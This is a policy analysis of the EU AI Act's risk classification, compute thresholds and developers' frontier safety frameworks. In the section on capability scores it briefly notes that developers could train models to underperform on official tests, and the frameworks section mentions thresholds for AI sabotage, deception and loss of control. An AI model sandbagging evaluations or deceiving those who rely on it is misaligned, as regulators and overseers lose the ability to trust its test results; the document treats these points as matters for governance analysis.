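If a program counts as an AI system, Article 6 then determines whether it is high-risk. This step is easy for the credit score, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which a credit score does by evaluating a person's finances from personal data. Here the legislators wrote something close to a rule, so a lender that accepts that its program is AI has very little left to argue about.

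The other route into the high-risk class is much less predictable. It covers AI that is a product needing third-party safety checks, or a "safety component" of one. The appliedAI Institute describes a platform that analyses lithium-ion batteries to improve their safety, performance and lifespan. The institute's reviewers could not classify it. If a manufacturer builds the platform into a product that needs third-party checks, it could be high-risk as a safety component. If an electricity company uses it to keep a storage site safe, it could be high-risk because the list also covers safety components in critical infrastructure. If a warehouse uses it only to decide when to replace the batteries in its handheld scanners, it probably isn't high-risk.

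Under the Act, the answer depends on the "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to stop providers from gaming this. A provider that markets a system for use almost anywhere, without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, will count as intending them. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure promotes it. The battery company would therefore have to describe its customers and their uses carefully, and keep every document consistent.

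It would also have to know what counts as a safety component. The European Parliament and Council changed the definition in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk rules. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance do not qualify. But any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts, whatever its purpose.

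The battery platform has a safety function as long as the company advertises safety. If the company stops doing so and sells only performance and lifespan, the question becomes what happens when the software fails. Separate hardware that cuts the power when the battery overheats might keep it safe, but without such hardware a missed warning could cause a fire. The new text is an improvement because an engineer can investigate this, although people can still disagree about how likely or direct the danger has to be.

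The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft came out on 19 May, less than eleven weeks before the high-risk rules were originally due to start. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the draft tells firms to use only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component and to ignore definitions in other product laws. The Act's definition then changed in July. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

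### What happened when people classified real systems

The best-known figure on how unclear the high-risk class is dates from before the Act became law. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI assessed 106 systems under the drafts then in circulation and classified 18 percent as high-risk, 42 percent as low-risk and 40 percent as unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, depending on how the unclear cases were resolved.

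That 40 percent figure is now out of date. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) confirms that the classifications were made before March 2023, more than a year before the final text. The database's web page adds that they do not account for the exemption for narrow tasks. The database covers mainly industrial systems, and some classifications were unclear only because the institute knew too little about the product.

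The appliedAI Institute's newer study of 628 startups applies the final Act, though it predates the Omnibus and the draft guidelines. A language model searched the web for descriptions of the startups' products and extracted 2,451 uses. Five models from different companies then voted on the risk class of each use, and human reviewers checked the results. The institute could not classify 69 startups, or 11 percent. Of the remaining 559, it put 142 (25.4 percent) in the high-risk class, 147 (26.3 percent) in the group that only has to disclose the use of AI, and 270 (48.3 percent) in the low-risk class.

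The two studies looked at different kinds of company and used different methods, so the drop from 40 percent to 11 percent doesn't show that unclear cases became less common as the law matured. In the newer study, reviewers who disagreed with the models or with each other discussed the case and picked the "most reasonable" class, so some doubtful cases will have ended up with a definite label. The reviewers also saw the models' answer before giving their own, but they still moved 55 of the 197 startups that the models had classified as high-risk into a lower class, 49 of them to low-risk.

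Many of the 69 failures came from missing information about the product, not from the wording of the Act. One startup sold an agent that scans world news, but its public description did not show whether the agent wrote summaries or only found articles. Another startup's product tracked people's movements on video, and the reviewers could not tell whether it could also identify them. The companies could easily answer both questions. The battery platform is a harder case because even its maker may not know where customers will install it.

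The institute also argues that its 25.4 percent refutes the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. But the forecast concerned applications, and the study counted a startup as high-risk if any one of its uses was. The startups had about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7 percent chance of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one high-risk use would be 1 − 0.93^4, or about 25 percent. A single startup's uses are surely not independent, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that the forecast and the institute's result could both be right. The reviewers also ignored the exemption for narrow tasks, and that omission would push their high-risk figure up.

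A public description can never contain everything that a system's developers know. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore had 78 employees of one large industrial company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire that turned the Act into a decision tree. The researchers watched the first 11 use it on their own projects, which included software for detecting fights in security camera footage from trains. The other 67 used the questionnaire alone.

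The observed group often struggled with the definition of an AI system and with "safety component", which has a different meaning in EU machinery law. Some also misread the bans, and thought about how someone might misuse their system when asked whether it was intended for a prohibited practice. In the larger group, 21 of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether some other EU product law required a third-party check. Answering it can require knowing the scope and procedures of about twenty separate laws.

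These results count against the drafting of Article 6 more than against open terms. The question that caused the most trouble has a definite answer, which a specialist in lift or medical-device law could supply. It is hard because the Act refers to so many other laws, and a rule written in precise terms could be just as complicated. The definition of an AI system is a fairer test of open terms, and the observed employees did have trouble with it. However, they took part before the Commission published its guidelines, and the study measured how difficult people found the questions without checking whether two people would classify the same system the same way. Such a check would be easy to run and would show more directly whether the terms are workable.

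### The missing standards and the Digital Omnibus

Once a system is classified as high-risk, its provider must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level and achieve "appropriate" accuracy, among other duties. The Act's drafters relied on technical standards to turn such words into procedures and tests. After the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty.

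The Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, the first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development then, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

In November 2025, the European Commission set out the Digital Omnibus in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*. As Mondaq explained, the high-risk rules would begin only after the Commission had decided that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. This was close to Hart's suggestion that penalties should wait until an agency has said what the standard requires.

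Legislators kept the two dates and dropped the condition. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026), and the member states' governments followed on 29 June, according to the law firm Garrigues. The regulation is dated 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

A fixed date lets companies plan. It also removes an incentive to stall for anyone on a standards committee who wants the rules to start later, since stalling no longer moves the date. But if the standards are late again, companies will have to interpret the open terms without them, or legislators will have to pass another postponement.

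The delay has made another open term, a significant change in design, more important. Under the European Parliament and Council's text, the high-risk duties will apply to a system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduces a credit score in November 2027, just before the rules start, could therefore keep using it for years without meeting those duties. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Lenders often refit their scores as new loans come in, and it's not obvious whether new weights in an old formula count as a significant change.

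### Whether the delay counts against open terms

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council mostly blamed administrative problems, citing late standards, late guidance and member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. They left the definition of an AI system and the list of high-risk uses unchanged. If the definition had been the main obstacle, they would probably have rewritten it when they amended the Act.

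The chapter on general-purpose models supports this explanation. It also has many open terms, and the Commission has not requested harmonised standards for it. Yet it took effect on schedule in August 2025, because the Commission had organised a code of practice that developers could follow instead. Companies could not be fined until a year later, which gave them time to adjust. The comparison is imperfect, since the chapter covers far fewer companies and has its own threshold for deciding which models carry systemic risk. But it suggests that open terms need not delay a law if someone supplies workable detail in time.

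The European Parliament and Council judged "safety component" differently. They wrote that the old definition did not make it clear enough to providers whether a system qualified, and that it risked covering systems that posed too little danger. Better-organised administrators might have reduced this problem with guidelines, but they could not have changed the definition. The legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. This should spare manufacturers from working under two definitions of the same term.

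The duty to train staff also relied on an open term that failed. From February 2025, companies that provide or use AI had to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff. Legislators concluded that this was unsuitable for many companies, especially small ones. They replaced it with a weaker duty to take measures that support literacy, with no obligation to guarantee any particular level, rather than specify how much was sufficient for whom. When companies ask for an unclear standard to be clarified, legislators may weaken it instead, a risk that Kaplow's cost comparison leaves out.

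The same law mixes precise and open terms more successfully in its ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which applies from 2 December 2026. The legislators described the banned images in detail, including whether an edit exposes more of the body. For general image generators, which people can misuse, they required only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Hart would have divided rules from standards in roughly this way, because the harm was specific enough to define, while the best safeguards will change as the technology does.

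The larger delay was partly administrative, but the drafters also bear some responsibility for it. They chose words such as "acceptable" and left committees of engineers to agree on what was acceptable. Part of that work is technical, but part of it is deciding how much unfairness or danger people should put up with, and a standards committee is unlikely to settle that faster than a parliament. Neither the Parliament's briefing nor the Omnibus explains why the standards were late, so we can only guess how much of the delay the wording caused. Since the law depended on details to be supplied later, it should at least have had a fallback in case they did not arrive.

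The lender still doesn't know whether its logistic regression counts as an AI system. The postponement gives the Commission sixteen more months to clarify its guidelines before the answer has financial consequences. In the Omnibus, legislators gave the Commission until August 2027 to issue guidance on how the Act fits with other product laws, but they set no deadline for revisiting the definition of an AI system.

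## The case for a measurable stand-in, tested on compute thresholds

A lender could more easily tell whether its credit score counts as AI if the AI Act defined AI by something measurable. The Act does use a measurable quantity to decide which general-purpose models carry extra duties. Legislators wanted those duties to apply to models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, but there was no agreed test for identifying them. They used training compute as a stand-in and set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

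Supporters of the threshold argue that a company can count operations early and with little effort, and that the count separates the few models that deserve a closer look from the rest. They don't claim that doing a lot of arithmetic is dangerous in itself.

### Why count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most detailed defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text and adjusting its parameters when it is wrong. Researchers have found that its average error, called the loss, falls in a regular way as developers use more compute. A model with lower loss usually does better at practical tasks. Such a model can do more damage if misused, and more people will be relying on it when it fails. Each of these links holds only roughly, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

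Their practical arguments are stronger. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, so a developer plans its compute before training starts. A capability test can only be run once the model exists, and by then a thief could already have stolen it. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model's design or data. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model. Finally, compute tracks spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at 2024 rental prices, which few startups or university labs would spend on one training run.

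They conclude only that compute makes a good first filter. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before studying the ecological risk in detail. Similarly, compute should determine which developers have to notify a regulator and test their models, and the test results should then determine which safeguards each model needs.

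The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, worked on the same problem with outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six studies in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In the study on compute, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. They also consider how an authority could detect hidden runs, for instance by monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers. Heim co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent endorsement of his earlier argument.

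### The arithmetic

For most language models the count takes one line. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, every time the model processes a token (a word or part of one). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With P parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is therefore about 6 × P × D. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

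6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One image generator in the guidelines used 200,000 chip-hours. If each chip had a top speed of 300 trillion operations a second and ran at half that speed, the total comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

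The European Commission sets its lower threshold at 10^23 FLOP of training compute. It treats a model above that threshold as general-purpose if the model can also generate language, or make images or video from text. The Act's preamble had instead suggested looking for at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission chose 10^23 because such models typically need that much compute.

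The Commission's own examples show how rough the match is. The model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP is above the threshold. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold during its consultation, but raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were academic research projects and unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

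Somebody also has to decide which operations count. If a developer generates 100 samples of text and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100 towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any other model from which the new one learns. It also accepts estimates that are up to 30 percent off, so a company that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Companies near a threshold can therefore argue over the meaning of "training compute" much as lenders argue over "AI system", though far fewer companies will ever be in that position.

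### The presumption and its exceptions

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross 10^25 FLOP. Because companies plan their compute, they may have to do this before training begins. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and does not match the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make a model safe, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and stop if it agrees, but the provider has to notify again if the facts change substantially.

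The Commission also writes that it interprets "high-impact capabilities" as a level that it expects to change as models improve. Its decisions will therefore follow the relative meaning of capability, although a court could disagree.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its capabilities and how many people use it.

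The European Commission also uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. The cut-off is one third of the original model's compute. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too. The cut-off doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further work never creates a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

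A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which can greatly change when it becomes a provider. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A company that knows this becomes a provider once it has used 10^26 FLOP on changes, while one that can't find out or estimate the figure becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth as much.

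Either figure is high. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent of the compute of the main training run. Excluding one small robotics model, the highest share they knew of was 14 percent. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Sun and colleagues raised an objection that is harder to answer, that a little further training can remove a model's safeguards. Another Joint Research Centre study proposes classifying modified models more directly, by how much their behaviour has changed.

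### One model between the lines

Other governments have set thresholds ten times higher than the EU's 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Schwab and colleagues note, and South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same threshold for its safety duties.

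Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, falls between these thresholds. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the same figure.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | What crossing it means | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
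| EU, lower line | 10^23 | Probably a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | Above |
| EU, upper line | 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Above |
| US order (revoked) | 10^26 | Developer reports to the government and shares safety test results | Below |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Counts as a frontier model | Below |
| South Korea | 10^26 | Duties to assess and reduce risks | Below |

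In the EU, Meta has until August 2027 to comply, because it put the model on the market before the chapter on general-purpose models took effect. In California and South Korea, Meta would have had to use 2.6 times as much compute for the thresholds to apply.

Heim and Koessler attribute the gap to the thresholds' different purposes. In mid-2024 a handful of models were above 10^25 and none was officially above 10^26. The EU was checking models that already existed, while the US government wanted early warning of the next generation. Both aims are reasonable, but neither figure was based on evidence about how much compute makes a model dangerous, because no one had any.

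By late 2026 other models were much better than Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta would have a good argument that the model isn't among the most advanced. Anyone who modified it would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, which is more than the EU's threshold for a whole model.

### Does compute still track capability?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. EU legislators agreed on their upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the trend continued, the compute needed would have halved about four and a half times by December 2026, and a developer could match a 10^25 model of 2023 with around 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of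 several, but it suggests that a model could now be well below the threshold and as capable as those the legislators had in mind.

Even models of about the same age can perform differently for the same amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores and compared the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its compute. A factor of two matters little when models range over many powers of ten, so these results support using compute as a coarse filter, but they also show that it cannot rank the capabilities of models close to the threshold.

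Heim and Koessler expected efficiency to improve and recommended moving the threshold as efficiency improved. They were less prepared for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, a few months after they wrote. The thresholds count only the operations used in training, not those a model performs while answering a user. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's presumption therefore covers GPT-4 but probably not o3-mini, although o3-mini is much better at mathematics and programming.

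Part of this is deciding which compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later training used so little compute. That advice is outdated, since developers now teach models to reason in a later stage of training that can use a lot of compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had scaled up this stage to roughly the size of the main run. The EU counts both stages, which looks like the better choice. But no count made in advance will reflect how long a user lets the model think, which could be a second or an hour.

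Distillation makes the problem worse. A developer trains a small student model to imitate a large parent model, and the student learns abilities that would otherwise have taken far more compute. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent, but it does count the compute the parent uses to write training text, unless that text is public.

Suppose a company has a parent model with 500 billion parameters that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of text with it takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on this text and 14 trillion other tokens, which takes another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's upper threshold, even if it can do much of what the parent can.

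Counting the parent's training would cause the opposite error, because even a tiny student of a large model would be presumed to have systemic risk. The Commission may still be able to cover students made by the parent's own developer. It treats whatever a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of that model's life, so it could argue that such a student shares the parent's status. The guidelines don't settle this, and the argument wouldn't cover a student that a rival trained on the parent's answers.

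A compute threshold can also cover too many models. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and only transcribes speech. It generates text and is above the lower threshold, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose because it does one narrow job. This is sensible, but officials still have to judge what "general" means whenever the threshold gives an odd result. Epoch AI looked for music, biology and game-playing models above the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP and found none that developers had disclosed. It did find video generators that are probably above it, such as OpenAI's Sora. These can produce convincing fakes but can't help anyone write a computer virus, so a single presumption of systemic risk fits them poorly.

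Some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute, which is why the US order set a separate, lower threshold for biology. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a low threshold would cover many laboratories. The tools' capabilities also depend more on data quality than on compute.

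Wrongly including a harmless model is easier to correct than missing a capable one. A company whose harmless model crosses the threshold knows about it and has a reason to object. When a capable model stays below the threshold, its developer has no duty to tell the Commission that the model may pose systemic risk, so officials have to notice the model themselves and then designate it. Efficiency gains, run-time reasoning and distillation all allow capable models to stay below the threshold. As these trends continue, the EU's system will depend less on the compute threshold and more on designation.

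### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI lists 33 models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that are probably below that threshold but that it can't rule out. The list seems to stop around mid-2025, so the number will be higher now. It also leaves out variants that developers built on the same base model.

Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and calls ten of them speculative. Many developers no longer publish their compute figures, so Epoch often has to infer them from benchmark scores or from how many chips a company owns. The law doesn't depend on these estimates, because providers have to give the Commission their own, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a company should have notified the Commission. Inferring compute from benchmark scores also means using capability as a stand-in for compute, which is the reverse of what the threshold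 does.

Forecasts all show the number of models above compute thresholds rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, put the number above 10^25 FLOP at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold used in California, by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a fixed threshold will have to examine many more models each year or decide which ones to ignore.

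### The dispute over updating 10^25

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold by delegated act when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pressing the Commission to raise the threshold and ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also favoured a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September.

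In February 2026 an internal Commission document listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same document postponed work on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk, as Bertuzzi (2026) also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a new figure, although observers expected tens of models to cross the old one within months. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August, but it seems to have issued no delegated act changing the threshold by early December.

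Postponing the designation criteria may matter more than postponing the new compute threshold. The Commission can already designate a model using the factors listed in the Act, but the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give each one. A provider below the threshold therefore has little idea what would get its model designated, and officials have little to cite if the provider objects.

People who call the threshold outdated can want it either raised or lowered, depending on what they think it should cover. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise, because the leading developers use far more compute than they did in 2023. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain level of dangerous ability, it should fall, because efficiency gains allow developers to reach that level with less compute. The Act's wording favours raising it, since the Act defines high-impact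 capabilities relative to the most advanced models and requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen is still as dangerous after a competitor releases a more capable one.

Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold up or down. Cheaper chips let more small companies reach a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it to limit their burden and the regulator's workload, but has no bearing on how dangerous a model is. Better defences, or evidence that existing models are less risky than people feared, would be a safety reason to raise it.

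Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help the companies that France and Germany had in mind. Mistral, the only EU company on Epoch AI's list, has two models on it, trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both would fall below the new threshold, as would every other model with a published estimate except xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although eight models on the list have no estimate.

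The threshold could also adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model. With Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and six models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above that. Nobody would have to pass a delegated act each time the technology changed. But one company's training run could change every other company's duties, and a developer planning a run would not know what the threshold would be when the run finished. Erben and colleagues instead propose regular reviews by regulators and expert groups, which would be slower but would give companies more notice.

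### Capability scores and user numbers

Some critics would replace compute with a measure closer to what the law is meant to address. "Effective compute" is the smallest change. It adjusts the count for better methods, so a model that performs as if it had used four times the compute is counted as having used that much. But the result depends on the choice of performance test. Heim and Koessler recommend that only companies use the measure, for internal purposes, until researchers agree on a method.

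A capability score would measure the Act's target more directly. The Commission could run a range of tests on every major model and see which ones scored close to the top. Another Joint Research Centre study proposes a method for identifying the capabilities the Act targets. The high scorers would include efficient models, models distilled from larger ones and models that reason at run time. An old model like Llama 3.1 405B would drop out without anyone having to change a threshold.

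Heim and Koessler object that small changes in how a tester words a question can change the score a lot, and that a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the official tests, or choose tests that produce flattering results. Commercial pressure limits this because companies advertise high scores to attract customers, but it offers the least protection for dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons, which companies don't advertise.

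A more serious problem is that nobody can score a model before it exists, so a law based only on scores could not require a developer to secure its computers before training. Forecasts of scores might partly solve this, and the Commission already accepts them from providers who want to rebut the presumption. Heim and Koessler considered such forecasts unreliable in 2024.

The number of users measures how widely a model's harms could spread. A mediocre model that millions of people rely on can cause widespread harm by giving bad medical advice, regardless of how much compute went into training it. The EU already places extra duties on online platforms that reach 45 million users a month. The AI Act treats a model as having a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users. The Commission considers this impact, among other factors, when it designates models.

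But a provider learns how many users a model has only after release, and nobody can count the users of a model that people download and run on their own machines. User numbers are also a poor guide to the worst misuse, which might need only one user. They would work best as an additional way to classify models as posing systemic risk, for popular models that are not especially advanced.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk are not substitutes because each serves a different purpose, and it applies this conclusion to both the EU and US rules. The EU could follow this by still requiring developers to notify the Commission at 10^25, which costs little, and using test results to decide who faces the more expensive duties. It would then need to publish the tests and the scores that trigger those duties, which is close to the work on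 designation criteria that it postponed in February 2026.

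## The case for thresholds written by developers, tested on their decisions

While the European Commission works out which test results should bring extra duties, leading AI developers have already written such conditions for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. These frontier safety frameworks consist of if-then commitments. If a model has a named dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, developing it further.

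### Why let developers write the conditions

People can agree on a conditional promise without agreeing about the future. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, made this argument in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever help anyone make a pathogen loses little by promising safeguards in case one does, while someone who expects it next year gets a plan in advance. Sunstein described agreements like this, in which people settle on a result without sharing a theory.

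A developer also doesn't have to define capability in general. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) concerns AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. "Significantly" is still vague, but a biologist would know what sort of people to recruit for a study and roughly what to measure. The AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" gives much less guidance.

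Developers see evidence that others don't. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that people who study only released models can argue that AI progress, apart from one jump, kept its old pace through 2026. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A regulator who relied on public information would have been slower to notice the change.

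A company can also correct its own wording quickly. Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026, while the EU still uses the compute threshold its legislators agreed on in 2023.

Anthropic (2026) reviewed its policy after two and a half years and said the commitments had made its own staff more disciplined. Staff had to meet a set standard before a launch, so they built increasingly accurate filters to block dangerous questions about chemistry and biology. The company has an interest in making this claim, but it did build the filters, and some competitors built similar ones.

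### How the tiers compare

The three companies and the EU's code of practice grade models in different ways. The table compares Anthropic's April 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and the code, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in July 2025.

| Scheme | Levels | Level for AI that speeds up AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
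| Anthropic | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | AI could replace all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | The company's own plans, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career assistant. Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
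| Google DeepMind | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | Tighter security, and a documented safety argument before release |
| EU code | "Systemic risk tiers" that each developer defines | None prescribed | Safeguards that the developer has described in advance for each tier |

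Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on use as well as ability. It covers AI systems with moderate skill at acting alone and deceiving people, if a company relies on them heavily and gives them access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it just by giving an existing model more access.

The code sets requirements for risk tiers but lets developers decide where each tier begins. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its own model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will reach the next tier. Two companies could therefore put equally dangerous models in different tiers and both comply with the code.

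In its April 2026 policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to define measurable tiers. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation, so Anthropic would have to satisfy that part of the code through other documents.

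Laws increasingly require such frameworks. Anthropic lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code as examples. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and makes large developers publish a framework and follow it. It lets them choose their own capability thresholds but defines the catastrophic risks they must consider, such as an incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The New York act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show another way of meeting its duties under the AI Act.

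In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, and it handles the statutory meaning in a separate compliance framework. Because the phrase is defined differently in the two documents, a regulator who wants to enforce a promise must first check which one contains it.

### Decisions without a conclusive test

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them concerned help for people with a basic technical background who wanted to make biological or similar weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants who planned with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. That was worrying, but producing a written plan falls far short of producing a weapon,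 and nobody could say whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. The company's staff could make that case for earlier models but not for Opus 4, so the stricter safeguards applied. Because the policy put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker safeguards, Anthropic could decide without settling what the model could do.

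OpenAI handled its ChatGPT agent similarly in July 2025. The agent could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

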